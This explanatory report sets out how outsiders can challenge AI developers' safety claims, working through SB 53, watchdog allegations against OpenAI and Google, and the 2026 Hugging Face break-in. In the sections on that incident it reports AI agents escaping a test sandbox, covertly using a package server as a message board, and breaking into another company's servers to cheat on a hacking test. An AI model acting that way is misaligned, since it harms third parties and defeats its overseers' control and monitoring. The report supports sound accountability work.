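# How affected people can contest an AI developer's safety claims

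## What a safety claim is and what it takes to challenge one

A safety claim is a public statement by an AI developer that its system is safe in some respect, or that the company does certain things to keep it safe. Developers make such claims when they promise to follow certain rules, report test results, describe how they monitor their systems, or assess how much danger remains. People outside the company sometimes dispute these claims. They may have been harmed themselves, or they may represent others who were.

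A 2026 case has most of the usual elements of a contested safety claim. During an internal test of their hacking ability, models at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21 and wrote in the same post that its tests run in "a highly isolated environment". In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a case that is still undecided. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled its customers and the public with assurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,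 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Who is affected, and what they cannot see

Affected people are a system's users, their families, outsiders whom the system harms, and groups acting for any of these or for the public. The outsiders may never have used the system. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and OpenAI reported that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Bonta argues much more broadly that a future incident could endanger anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. That may be right, but someone who is only at risk has no damage to point to yet, and so has very little to support a challenge.

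The developer holds nearly all the evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An outsider could not have run any of these searches, although METR's request for data helped expose the gap in the first one.

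Internal discussion is even harder for outsiders to reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) disclosed events that nobody could have discovered by testing ChatGPT from outside. One of the company's teams had seen an agent (a model acting with little human direction) get onto the internet against the rules in late May. The same team had also seen an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know that the board existed.

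Outsiders know what OpenAI has said publicly but mostly have to infer what it has done. In one sentence of Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against the company, the state's Attorney General pleads OpenAI's public statements from "personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief", a legal formula for things a party has reason to believe but did not witness.

### Where the claims appear

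Some of the most detailed safety claims appear in safety frameworks and system cards. In a safety framework, a developer publishes its rules for assessing severe risks and the safeguards that each level of risk requires. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A system card is released with a model and describes the developer's tests and safeguards for it.

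A risk report is the developer's argument about how much danger its models pose, with the evidence for it. Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025, alongside a review by METR. Anthropic's fuller *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a wider scope than a system card. It covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, assesses the safeguards as well as the models' abilities, and ends with a rating for each of four catastrophic risks. Developers also make safety claims in blog posts, press statements and advertising, usually with much less support.

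### Five kinds of claim

What would show a claim to be false depends on what kind of claim it is.

A company's promise to do something is easy to check if it has a date and a visible result. On July 21, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report "in the coming weeks", and it did so on August 26. Anthropic wrote in February that it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, and the next one came out in mid-August. Anyone could have noticed if either document had not appeared. Promises about what happens inside the company are harder to check. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and proving that requires both the policies and a record of what staff did.

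OpenAI's description of a "highly isolated environment" is a factual claim about testing or monitoring, so records of traffic leaving that environment could contradict it. Hugging Face had traces of the intrusion on its own servers, which were enough to show that the isolation had failed in July. According to OpenAI's later timeline, an agent had already reached the internet through the same package-download software on May 26, eight weeks before the company published that description. Before releasing that timeline, OpenAI had added that the environment gave the models no "direct" internet access. The word "direct" matters because the models got out through software that did have a connection.

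Statements of fact can also be wrong for a long time without anyone outside the developer noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic listed such filters among its protections, and it came to light in Anthropic's own risk report that August.

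A measured result is a number from a test or survey, and critics can refute it by recounting or repeating the measurement. Anthropic's February report relied in part on a survey about how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to some non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. The miscount makes the published figure wrong, while the other faults mean that even a correct figure would prove little. Where the measurement concerns a model's outputs, outsiders can sometimes repeat it with an ordinary account, but to contradict a published failure rate they have to show how often the failure occurs, not just produce one alarming conversation.

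A judgement that a risk is low is much harder to test. In February Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research and development as "very low". No single event could refute this rating, because unlikely things happen, and a year without incidents is the usual result whether the risk is low or moderate. A challenger has to challenge the reasoning behind it. METR did this and concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, though it agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

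Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives critics more specific claims to challenge, since it divides the case about misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims. The first is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and evidence of such capabilities would weaken everything that depends on it. That month Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Critics can dispute a threshold more easily than a rating such as "low". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early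 warning threshold.

General reassurance to consumers is the loosest kind of safety claim. By October 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT does to children and adults. The company responded that it had built safety protections into ChatGPT for children and would keep improving the model. The first part of that response is true if ChatGPT has any such protections at all. According to the news site PPC Land, Florida's complaint cites similar language from OpenAI's website, including the company's mission to make artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity. A challenger can rarely prove such statements false, and so has to show that they gave people a false impression. The best evidence for that is what the company knew at the time, which is why Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, as the Associated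 Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports.

A vague claim rules out almost nothing. OpenAI described an environment as "highly isolated" without saying how many escapes would make that description false, so it can treat each escape as an exception. Anthropic's February report has a milder version of the problem. Its summary table rates three of the four risks "very low", two of them with the addition "but not negligible", and a sentence just below the table describes all four as "low". A critic who wants to say that a rating later rose must first settle which February wording counts. It is usually better to look for a nearby sentence that commits the company to a date, a count, a threshold or a named safeguard than to dispute the adjective.

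### The steps of a challenge

1. Fix the exact words and the date. Companies revise their pages: OpenAI added two sets of updates to its July 21 post within eight days. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's February report, one of the text as it first received it and one that anticipated a revision, so readers can tell which criticism belongs to which version.

2. Obtain contrary evidence, in a form that someone else can check. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard report that names the system, gives the times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy that the flaw violates. For bad outputs they also want statistics on how often relevant prompts produce them.

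3. Put the evidence before someone who can act. The developer can repair a fault, and a court can order a remedy. A newspaper can do neither, though it may get the attention of both. This step fails more often than one might expect: Longpre and Appel write that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell one developer when several have the same flaw, and that many companies offer nothing better than an email address.

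4. Get an answer to the point. A company can respond at length without giving one. Bonta alleges that OpenAI met the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In the statement reported by Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

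5. Get a correction or a remedy. California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money and profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It has asked for these things and has not won them.

### Outcomes, and what counts as a finding

Six outcomes serve to compare one challenge with another:

- No response: the developer does not address the challenge.
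- Public reply: it answers publicly but changes nothing.
- Changed wording: it corrects, qualifies or withdraws the claim.
- Changed product or practice: it alters the system, or the way it builds, tests or monitors systems.
- Compensation or penalty: it pays the people harmed, or pays the state.
- Formal finding: a court or regulator with the authority to do so decides whether the claim was false or misleading, or whether the developer broke the law.

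A single case can produce several of these, and they do not always come in this order. It is also easy to credit a change to the wrong cause. On August 26, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September. The later lawsuit cannot have caused OpenAI's changes. The incident itself, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16, is a much better explanation.

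An allegation is a claim one side makes before anyone has tested it. Bonta's complaint rests on "information and belief" throughout, and at least one passage fits poorly with OpenAI's account. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own telling, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI wrote in August that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, that its investigation made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. Logs and emails could settle the matter, but so far the public has only these two versions. When one party reports that the other has admitted something, that report is also an allegation until the admission itself is available.

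A settlement is an agreement to end a dispute, often with a payment and often without any admission. A company may settle a weak case against it to save legal costs, or a strong one to keep its documents private, so a payment alone does not show whether the safety claim was false. A finding requires a decision-maker to weigh the evidence and rule on the question. A judge who dismisses a suit because the wrong person brought it has made a ruling, but has not established that the developer's claim was true. An expert review, however careful, is not a formal finding either, so METR's conclusions are evidence but do not bind anyone.

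### The routes

The main routes differ in who can use them and in what they bring to light.

| Route | Who can use it | Evidence it yields | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Anyone | Conflicts between a promise and later publications | The developer, or a regulator where a law applies |
| Reports of harm | Users, families, harmed organisations | First-hand accounts, saved chats, traces on their own systems | The developer at first, then perhaps a regulator or court |
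| Independent tests | Researchers and others with ordinary access | Repeatable failures and how often they occur | The developer |
| Bug bounties | Testers who accept the company's rules | Faults of the kinds the company has defined | The developer |
| Invited reviews | Reviewers the developer admits | An expert judgement based on non-public data | The reviewer on the conclusion, the developer on any change |
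| Insiders' disclosures | Current and former employees | Internal documents and testimony | A regulator or court, if one takes up the matter |
| Government investigations | Attorneys general and regulators | Documents and answers obtained by subpoena | A regulator or court |
| Private lawsuits | People with a legal claim | Documents and sworn answers from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence | A judge or jury, unless the parties settle |

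Better access tends to come with conditions. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw far more, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they had found most informative. A subpoena does not require the developer's consent. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to state investigators, though it had publicly disclosed only 27.

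## Checking a company's promises against its own publications

The easiest way to challenge a safety claim is to compare two of the developer's published documents, which takes an afternoon. A critic finds a sentence in the safety framework of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that", then looks in a new model's system card for the developer's statement that the model can do it. If the card includes that statement but shows no sign of the promised safeguard or test, the developer may have broken the promise, kept it without publishing the evidence, or understood the sentence differently.

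xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provided a simple example in 2025. In August it published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a score of 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, credits the watchdog AI Lab Watch with pointing out the violation. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the limit was a number, the company could not dispute that the model had exceeded it and had to argue about scope instead. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. At the time no Californian law obliged xAI to keep the promise.

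### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 turned promises of this kind into legal duties. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. These companies have four duties that matter for this kind of challenge:

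- They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It has to address ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the company's internal use of its own models, but the company chooses the content.
- If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under the framework, with the results. A system card can serve for this.
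- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how they manage it, or about whether they follow their framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The good-faith exemption covers only statements. As the law is written, a company can still face a penalty if it sincerely misreads its own framework and so fails to follow it.

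Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A family whose child was harmed through a chatbot would get little from these provisions.

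Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The text does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a system card with three missing results is one violation or three. Either way, the sums are small for companies of this size. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion in annualised revenue, a rate of $1 million in less than half an hour.

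SB 53 does not require any state body to compare developers' frameworks with their system cards, and it does not require developers to hire an auditor. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the companies' assessments of risks from internal use, but these are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Routine checking therefore falls to whoever is willing to read the published documents, and SB 53 gives a reader who finds a breach no right to sue.

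New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher notes. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to large developers with annual revenues over $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York has also opened registration for the companies the act covers, which SB 53 does not provide for.

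### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, publicly accused the company of breaking the law with this release. The group had done similar work in 2025, when it rated AI companies on the safety pledges they had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

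OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the model was the company's first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity. "High" describes a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out and applied the rating as a precaution.

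The rating triggers safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a table sets out each capability threshold, the risk that comes with it and the safeguards required. The row for "High" cyber capability lists four:

- security controls
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment
- safeguards against misalignment, for "large-scale internal deployment"
- contributions to better cyberdefence policies and tools

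The Midas Project's allegation concerned the safeguards against misalignment, which are supposed to stop a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

In the system card, OpenAI comes close to admitting that it did not have the safeguards that its framework may have required. The company was monitoring all internal use of Codex that went through its standard set-ups, but it did so asynchronously, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. By OpenAI's own account, the monitoring did not protect against harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". An outsider could hardly have discovered this any other way, because the safeguards concern the company's private use of its own model.

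OpenAI's position was that the framework did not require the safeguards. In a note in the same card, published before the Midas Project made its accusation, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

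The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's description of the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities might get past sandboxing and monitoring, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a safeguard against that danger has little purpose when the model has only one of the abilities. But the safeguards column contains no such condition, though it contains others, such as the restriction to large-scale internal deployment. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were not ambiguous. Calvin was not a neutral reader, since the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode among the bill's sponsors. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi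 Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion as Calvin.

A second table in the framework has an entry on long-range autonomy, which calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has high capabilities in any tracked category. Read literally, this would have applied to several earlier OpenAI models, which the company was already treating as "High" in biology. But if the entry covers only models that also have long-range autonomy, it supports OpenAI. The column's heading, "Potential response", weakens the promise further. The critics have the better reading of the main table, but the document as a whole is less clear than they suggest.

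Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson, citing proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" it. OpenAI was more cautious in its card, where it wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes such as TerminalBench. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

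The card itself contains evidence for the group's side. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had early access and observed the model still producing new results after tens of hours of work on security problems. This doesn't show that the model could run an attack with nobody directing it, but it makes it harder to be confident that it could not. OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. When it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, it assumed the model had it, but when it could not properly measure autonomy, it relied on the lack of evidence.

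The legal case is less clear than the textual one. To penalise OpenAI for failing to comply with its framework, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the framework required the safeguard. A charge of misleading the public would be harder to prove because, although the card's introduction refers to "activating the associated safeguards", the card later discloses the weakness in the monitoring and the company's reading of the rule.

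OpenAI could have avoided most of this by changing the sentence before the release. SB 53 would have allowed that, as long as the company published the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to choose a plan, be honest about it and follow it until the company changes the plan.

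### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53, while keeping the Preparedness Framework in use. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year and had not followed the new document for any major release since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories. The system cards for the three releases do not mention a tier.

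OpenAI's wording is looser than that. The company says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. Forlini also reports that each tier has its own safeguards, but the framework does not tie any safeguards to particular tiers. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

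A stronger version of the allegation rests on the framework's section on reporting. OpenAI states there that it documents the results of its risk assessments in what SB 53 calls a transparency report, and that it publishes details in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. It states elsewhere in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 separately requires a published summary of such assessments and their results. Together, these passages mean that each release should have come with some result on loss of control, whether or not OpenAI expressed it as a tier.

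How much the missing tiers matter depends on the category, because OpenAI was still publishing ratings under the older framework.

| Risk category | Tiers in the new framework | Nearest rating in the Preparedness Framework | Within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | "High" resembles tier 2, and "Critical" has almost the same wording as tier 3 | Yes, if the model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
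| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | For biology and chemistry, "High" matches tier 2 and "Critical" matches tier 3 | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | No |
| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls exploratory except on self-improvement | Only partial: AI self-improvement is a tracked category | Yes, if the model evades control |

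The omission for cyber offence is mostly a matter of form, because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under its older Preparedness Framework, and comparing the definitions shows that this amounts to tier 3. Readers can't make that comparison for loss of control, because that framework has no full equivalent, as the Midas Project also pointed out. The loss of control omission is the more serious one, given that the Hugging Face incident happened the same year.

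OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". Its website similarly presents the newer framework as applying parts of the existing approach to particular legal obligations. That is a fair answer on hacking and biological weapons. On loss of control, OpenAI could have settled the matter by pointing to a result it published at launch, in a system card or anywhere else, but it does not do so in the statements Forlini quotes.

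The two allegations rest on different evidence. In February, OpenAI had itself described the weakness of its monitoring, and the argument was about what it had promised. In September, the evidence was mainly that assessment results were missing from the system cards. Their absence does not show that OpenAI skipped the assessments, but it matters legally because SB 53 requires companies to publish the results as well as do the assessments.

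### What came of the allegations

Neither allegation has led to a public finding. In February a representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones on AI transparency, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

The state later acted against OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face incident. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) ties the formal investigation to that incident, and also mentions broader monitoring of AI companies' compliance with California law. The caption of the Attorney General's November complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. There is no good reason to credit the Midas Project with either the investigation or the complaint.

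The disputed safeguard came up again in July. After the break-in at Hugging Face, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for internal use, according to Fortune (2026). The incident began with models that OpenAI was using internally, which made the earlier concern look more reasonable. But it involved different models, and it cannot settle what the framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

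It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the clearer wording it promised. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules because of an earlier breakout by its agents. The May 2026 framework does not clarify the disputed sentence. It omits the specific rule on misalignment safeguards for internal use, so the text that the Midas Project relied on in February is no longer in the document that OpenAI designates for SB 53. OpenAI wrote the new framework to meet both European and Californian requirements, so it had enough reason to write a new document even without pressure from critics.

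So far, each allegation has led to a public reply but no change that can be traced to it. OpenAI promised clearer wording, but it made that promise in the system card, before the first allegation.

### A missing evaluation at Google

Google faced a similar challenge in February 2026. On February 12 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google commits in its framework to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher recounts that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new evaluations for Deep Think.

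A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson said that Google had also run new safety tests and that the results supported the launch. Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card (a document much like a system card) for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that users had therefore spent that week using an unannounced frontier model.

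That is plausible but not proven, and Google may have planned the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro long before anyone asked about Deep Think. The enquiry was still useful, because Google first implied that the old evaluations were enough, then said in its second answer that it had done new ones. If so, Google had done tests without telling the public, and outsiders could not judge them.

### The incentive to promise less

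A company's lawyers will prefer vague promises if only precise ones can lead to a penalty. Gallagher argues that this has already happened at Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed commitments. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. The framework has risk tiers but, in Gallagher's account, no binding safeguards for them. It is so easy to comply with that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had done so.

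OpenAI also now has two documents, and they differ most clearly at the top of the cyber scale. Under the OpenAI framework of 2025, a "Critical" rating means that the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In the OpenAI framework of 2026, tier 3 covers almost exactly the same ability but does not require a halt. OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model if it judges the remaining risk to be above an acceptable level. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI said Astra had reached the critical threshold and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could add stronger controls. A critic arguing that pausing some work is not a halt would have to rely on the 2025 framework, which is not the one OpenAI designates for SB 53.

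Competition, as well as the law, puts pressure on these promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if a promise becomes very expensive to keep once a model crosses a threshold, the company has a reason to decide that the model has not crossed it, and competition would create that reason even without SB 53.

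Published promises are still useful because they give critics a fixed text. Without one, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the GPT-5.3-Codex card. A published text also lets critics notice when a company withdraws a promise. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. SB 53 now requires the developers it covers to justify material changes publicly.

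Moving the detailed promises into a voluntary document may also protect a company less than Gallagher suggests. SB 53 bans any materially false or misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the ban is not limited to the designated framework. If OpenAI announced that it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it had not, the announcement itself could break the law, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. A company can avoid this risk by not saying whether it complied, but critics can then challenge its silence.

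There is less agreement about what should replace self-written rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good ones. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical details but thinks companies should not write them either. Gallagher points to financial auditing, where an independent body sets the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight, though no such body exists for AI.

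In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI urged California to add requirements to the statute for stronger cybersecurity and for monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test their models. A company could not reword these duties in its own framework. They could also be expensive to meet, and Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost would burden smaller developers most and might protect OpenAI from competition.

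## Reports from people and organisations that were harmed

Comparing published documents reveals only what the developer chose to publish. People harmed by a system may have evidence the developer has never seen, such as server logs or saved conversations. This evidence is most useful against a claim that something does not happen. One break-in shows that a test environment has failed to contain a model, and one saved chat shows that a chatbot has given a dangerous answer.

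Reports of harm are weak evidence of how often a failure happens. People report harm only if they notice it, suspect that AI caused it and know where to report it, and they can't tell how many others had no trouble. It can be just as hard to establish that the AI caused the harm. A chat log may show that a chatbot encouraged someone's delusion, but the person may already have been ill, and the log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Causation is easier to establish for computer intrusions, because servers record which command caused which change. Even then, the victim may not know who sent the commands, as Hugging Face did not in July 2026.

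### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hacking test that OpenAI's models escaped was a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. Agents running on two of the models guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers and broke in to look for them. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, July 11. According to OpenAI, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

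Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion itself, which few victims could have done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. The company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then used AI agents running GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

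On July 16 Hugging Face published what it knew and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. It could show that an autonomous system had broken in, but it did not know which model had powered the attack.

Hugging Face's later forensic timeline was more detailed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Much of this came from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base, which Hugging Face recovered while responding to the intrusion. Without those logs, its record would have been largely limited to what happened on its own systems.

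### When OpenAI knew

Besides describing an isolated test environment, OpenAI's post of July 21 made a claim about monitoring that these records can test: "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The dates in OpenAI's August technical report show what the team had discovered, and when:

- **June 27:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package-download software as a message board and a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
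- **July 5:** After the same software crashed, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on July 7.
- **July 8:** Agents got back onto the internet.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 17:** OpenAI, having read Hugging Face's disclosure, contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
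- **July 19:** An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems started an investigation.
- **July 20:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response to the break-in. It had also come across an OpenAI server name and the same storage account.

So the claim of internal discovery is accurate only in a narrow sense. OpenAI's alert concerned an attack on OpenAI, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, and OpenAI connected the two by matching its evidence with Hugging Face's. But in the July 21 post the claim directly follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so most readers would have concluded that OpenAI had detected that attack.

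Two people gave Reuters a different date, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. They said OpenAI realised on July 16, after reading Hugging Face's post, that its agent was responsible. If so, OpenAI already knew when it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI's version is more detailed and has stayed fairly consistent. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, took much the same sequence from a talk the company gave at a security conference in early August. But both accounts come from OpenAI, so the emails between the two companies would be better evidence.

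The June 27 alert matters more than the dispute over July 16, because the monitoring worked and people looked at the result and let the test continue. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escapes in the weeks before the attack, and OpenAI's own report contains good evidence of this. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

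OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Outsiders can't check this claim. Detecting this incident is also a fairly easy test if OpenAI developed the monitoring with the incident in mind, as it did with the methods for its retrospective reviews.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

The companies agree on how the agents got into Hugging Face and on what their aim was. Hugging Face could only infer the aim from the five customer datasets the agents took, which seemed to be connected with hacking exercises. OpenAI had the models' written reasoning, which confirmed that they were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he had asked OpenAI to release these records in redacted form.

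The accounts differ more in scope. Hugging Face's first post mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's August report describes agents running code on 41 servers, downloading four private code repositories, and obtaining credentials for Hugging Face's internal network and messaging system. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change, but nobody accepted it. The report describes a more serious intrusion than the first post did, though it doesn't contradict Hugging Face's assurance that its published software was clean.

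The victim also wrote about a single agent, while OpenAI described many. The Jerusalem Post reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reviewed the incident at OpenAI's invitation and counted more than 700 agents taking part.

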